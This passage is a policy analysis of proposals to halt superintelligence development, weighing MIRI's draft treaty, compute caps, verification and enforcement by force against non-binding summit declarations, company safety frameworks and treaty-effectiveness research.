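Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a trigger because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, they add, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive monitoring. AI chips also continue to spread while governments wait. They would rather stop too early and accept the downsides, including the loss of whatever benefits better AI would have brought.

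### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Critics of compute limits point to two ways around them: hiding the chips, or needing fewer of them.

Larger clusters are harder to hide. The chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, and satellites can detect the building, its electrical equipment and its heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips. Sixteen H100s draw only 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out on a city's grid. The draft gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but its timetable allows two years to find those of 16 to 100 chips. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in 117 days.

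Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. If 1,000 of them stayed hidden in one place, they could complete a banned training run in about 12 days.

One such run would not produce superintelligence with 2025 methods. Developers had already trained at least 50 larger models by then. A run a thousand times larger would take the same 1,000 chips 32 years. Small hidden clusters are therefore dangerous mainly if algorithms improve, and they have improved fast. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about two years. To maintain the same protection, governments would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to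 less than one after three. About a year after that, the limit would cover ordinary home computers.

The research ban is meant to address this problem, and it is the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach unnoticed. A single idea can also greatly reduce the computation needed. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

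Better technology would help with only part of verification. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible means, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, monitoring devices built into chips. Such devices could show remotely what a chip is doing, but Scher and colleagues expect that developing versions able to resist a capable state will take two to five years. Scher (2025) acknowledged in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. The parties could probably verify a ban on very large training runs, but a ban on ideas would depend much more on informants and on researchers' willingness to obey the law.

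Delay makes a treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues focused their checks on new training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Models have since become far more capable, so a treaty signed now would probably also have to monitor how people use existing AI.

### Enforcement by force

Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He later said he was not proposing nuclear strikes. But an airstrike could start a war that makes a nuclear exchange likely.

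Under Article XII of MIRI's draft, any party with credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

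These restraints are weakest in the cases where a war would do the most harm. The Council reviews an action only after it has begun, and neither the United States nor China could be found at fault without its own consent. Countries outside the agreement have not promised not to retaliate, and a treaty cannot take away their legal rights. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attack, and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

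Scher and colleagues answer that an explicit threat deters cheating and that clear rules make the threat harder to abuse. MIRI adds that states which understood the danger might attack even without the agreement, which offers them alternatives such as inspections and dispute resolution. The draft cites as precedents the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. People who defended Yudkowsky's article in 2023 pointed to Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a wider war. But in all these cases a nuclear power struck a country without nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence of what would follow an attack on a data centre in China or the United States.

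In the online argument over Yudkowsky's article, one participant called his plan reasonable for someone who put the chance of catastrophe above 99% but "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. Another replied that even a 15% risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AI than of nuclear war.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why they disagreed. Suppose the threat of airstrikes removes a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI and adds one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war. If the AI risk is 99%, the threat lowers it by almost ten points, which is worthwhile to anyone who thinks extinction is at least as bad as nuclear war. If the AI risk is 1%, the threat lowers it by only a tenth of a point, which is worthwhile only to someone who thinks extinction is more than ten times as bad. At 15%, the threat lowers the AI risk by one and a half points, and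 whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the two assumed effects, for which nobody has good estimates.

### When the ban would end

MIRI's agreement has no expiry date, and MIRI expects that the halt might last for decades. It suggests some conditions for lifting the halt: a field of safety research with years of success, an established consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. The articles themselves include none of these conditions and assign nobody to judge whether they have been met. The parties would review the agreement every three years, but only the Council could amend it, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

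Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can shorten it if the work goes well. That is a fair reason not to fix an end date, but a weaker reason to leave out a test for when the halt should end, because a ban with no agreed end gives an impatient government an excuse to leave. Scher and colleagues also expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

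A good test of whether an AI is safe would be hard to write. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on experts recognising when a model has become too dangerous. MIRI's cap doesn't require that judgement at the start, but lifting the ban would require someone to judge that a superintelligence would be safe before anyone had built one.

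## The case for non-binding norms and the evidence on both sides

Defenders of summit declarations argue that governments can get a weak agreement now, that a strong one may never come, and that weak agreements sometimes grow into strong ones. They do not usually claim that a declaration could stop a dangerous AI. Yoshua Bengio took this view of the companies' promises at Seoul. He said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" but still called them "an important step forward", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

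### What soft law offers

Scholars of international law treat the softness of an agreement as a matter of degree. An agreement can be more or less binding and more or less precise, and it can give an outside body more or less power to apply it. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspectors, while the Seoul commitments are fairly detailed but not binding. Negotiators who cannot get a binding, precise agreement with outside enforcement can choose which of these features to give up.

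Non-binding agreements are quicker to reach. The British government announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, and 28 countries had agreed to its declaration by November. A protocol on the illicit tobacco trade that countries adopted in 2012 came into force only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a review of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The review also warns that treaty talks can fail or produce something unworkable, and that their costs come long before any benefits.

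Governments also give up less control under non-binding norms, which don't let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. The United States and China both signed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, though neither has accepted a binding international limit on AI development.

Non-binding agreements also suit a subject that nobody yet understands well, because governments can revise them without renegotiating a treaty. This argument is weaker against MIRI's draft, which lets a technical body adjust the limits as knowledge improves.

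Finally, summits can produce shared facts and institutions. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts from 33 countries contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Shared facts matter because governments that disagree about the danger are unlikely to accept binding limits on it. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a nuclear precedent, the 1955 meeting in Geneva where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed civilian nuclear power. Campos and Touzet credit such meetings with drawing attention to nuclear safety and creating a forum for the rival powers. The conference's influence is hard to isolate, however, because diplomats were already negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency by then.

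Soft law can also hinder binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argued that hard and soft law often work against each other, and criticised other scholars for treating them almost entirely as alternatives or complements. For example, a government that dislikes a binding rule can promote a softer text that conflicts with it.

### Do companies keep unenforced promises?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had joined only five months before the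 cut-off.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. But Wang and colleagues counted a lack of disclosure as failure, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the companies also build few models of their own. The audit therefore shows only what outsiders could confirm, and some companies may have done more than they disclosed. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether companies acted because of their promises or would have done the same without them.

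The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly met every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

Some companies published their frameworks late. By December 2025, the number of signatories had grown from sixteen to twenty, and twelve of them had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models. Ten of the twelve were original signatories. The eight without a framework included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. Every signatory had promised at Seoul to stop development in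 extreme cases, but METR found conditions for doing so in only eight of the twelve frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover what companies wrote, and a company could do better or worse in practice.

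The standard was demanding, and one of the researchers, Campos, has criticized such policies since 2023. But even a lenient grader would find some of the gaps. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Such wording makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

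The promise to pause has fared worst. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

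Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller account of its experience, which partly supports each side. Its policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it had put its third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. But the company thought that some stronger protections might be impossible without collective action, and it found that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. A treaty that depends on a trigger, like the Existential Risk Observatory's, would face the same difficulty with testing.

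Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). None of the nine companies in the index scored above a D+ for efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe, and six got an F. The institute campaigns for binding rules, so it has a stake in these findings, but Anthropic's own explanation confirms that it retreated from its commitment.

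The companies have thus tended to keep the promises that demand little of them and to weaken the promise to halt, which could make them fall behind competitors. This supports the advocates' claim that companies won't stick to a voluntary halt. It is weaker evidence against voluntary testing and disclosure, which many companies carry out.

Governments did not keep to their plans either. At Seoul, ministers had planned to propose thresholds for severe risks, but the Paris statement left those risks out. Campos and Touzet add that the French organisers left follow-up on the companies' frameworks out of the programme, although the frameworks were due that week. The organisers also sidelined the scientists behind the *International AI Safety Report*, and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". A new host with different priorities was able to interrupt the process because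 no treaty body or permanent secretariat existed to continue it.

### Do soft norms lead to binding rules?

The AI safety institutes are the summits' most lasting product. The British and American governments announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit. Scholefield and colleagues report that Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU had set up similar bodies by early 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that they have since spread to more countries.

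Neither the British nor the American government gave its AI safety institute the power to stop a model, and both dropped "Safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. But a treaty would need people who know how to test advanced AI, and the Existential Risk Observatory's proposal would rely on these institutes, so in this case a non-binding measure built part of what the advocates want.

Law has also followed voluntary practice. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show compliance by signing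 a code of practice that requires a framework with measurable risk levels.

Anthropic says voluntary frameworks helped inform both, as well as New York's RAISE Act, and GovAI calls the frameworks a foundation for all three. The resemblance is close, but the Seoul summit accounts for only part of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, and nine more companies did so afterward. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before Seoul, so the summit's commitments could have shaped the code's contents but did not cause the law behind it.

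The frameworks may have given California a milder model to copy after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. They displaced the stricter bill only if it could have become law without them, and there is little sign of that.

The new laws made the procedure mandatory but left developers much of their discretion. Under SB 53, a developer must follow its framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. A company's promise to pause is therefore binding in California only while the company chooses to keep it in its framework. The laws are also regional, so their reach is limited, as a national rule's would be.

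#### Ozone and biological weapons

The ozone treaties are the best precedent for starting with a weak agreement. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed its members to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required deep cuts in the most important ozone-depleting chemicals and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. Governments later agreed to phase the chemicals out. The world has now eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article that is otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties.

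The precedent fits AI only in part. The Vienna Convention was a treaty, with legal members and regular meetings, so it shows how a weak treaty can grow but is less useful as evidence about declarations. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, much as a few companies make AI chips today. But the chemical companies could develop substitutes, which allowed people to keep using refrigerators. A halt to frontier AI would require companies to give up their most valuable product, with no obvious replacement.

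The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a treaty without inspection rights can fail. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the cause only in 1992.

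Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of checks, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Agreement on new obligations remains difficult, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an article on the regulation of made-to-order DNA. The advocates are right that legal force alone is not enough. The convention also gives reason to doubt that a soft start will lead to firm rules later.

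#### What the studies of treaties found

It is easy to pick individual precedents that suit an argument. In a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues instead reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Poirier and Hoffman summarised the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some appeared to do harm.

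Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties work better. Poirier and Hoffman concluded that new treaties without it are unlikely to be worth the effort, which strongly supports the advocates' main demand. However, arrangements for oversight, transparency and complaints were not associated with better results. This does not refute the advocates, who want verification and enforcement together, but it should worry anyone who would settle for inspections alone. Poirier and Hoffman studied enforcement measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, not anything like an airstrike on a data centre.

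Defenders of soft norms can also cite the review. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its later entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation does. If so, a declaration might have some of the same effect. But the review covered only treaties, so it is not evidence that declarations work.

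Its findings may overstate how well enforcement works, because governments choose which treaties to join and may accept sanctions most readily where they already intend to comply. The effect of a security treaty is especially hard to measure because success often means that something did not happen, so failing to find an effect does not prove that there was none.

### Could governments agree on a treaty in time?

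The US delegation rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where it also signed the declaration. President Trump rejected it again in September, during the week of the UN General Assembly. The strongest practical argument for soft norms is that the country with most of the leading developers will sign a declaration but refuses to give an international body authority over AI.

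Trump has been more willing to deal directly with China. By mid-September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for his coming meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

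The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not specify any, while China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In that respect, it was weaker than even the Bletchley Declaration, which governments put in writing.

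China is more open than the United States to international institutions. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and it says the UN should have a central role in governing AI. But cooperation on AI is a much smaller step than a ban on superintelligence. China does not agree to cap training or allow foreign inspections in either that proposal or its account of the Shenzhen talks.

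Treaty advocates reply that political will can change abruptly, and events in 2026 provide some evidence for this. In February, Anthropic wrote that discussion of AI safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" in the United States. Seven months later, it topped the agenda for a meeting of the world's two most powerful leaders. A bilateral agreement would also avoid the global bodies that the United States objects to, and the PNAS review found some sign that treaties work better when fewer countries negotiate them.

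The Cold War offers a more complete example. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years about banning nuclear tests. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war, and less than ten months later they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, most of which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

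A similar shock could make an AI treaty possible, and the first version would probably cover what governments can already detect, such as very large training runs. Engineers may still need years to build secure monitoring devices, and political will would not shorten that time. A shock would also come too late if the first serious accident with superintelligence killed everyone, as Yudkowsky expects. His plan could work only if a weaker system caused the shock, or if leaders accepted his argument before anything had gone badly wrong.
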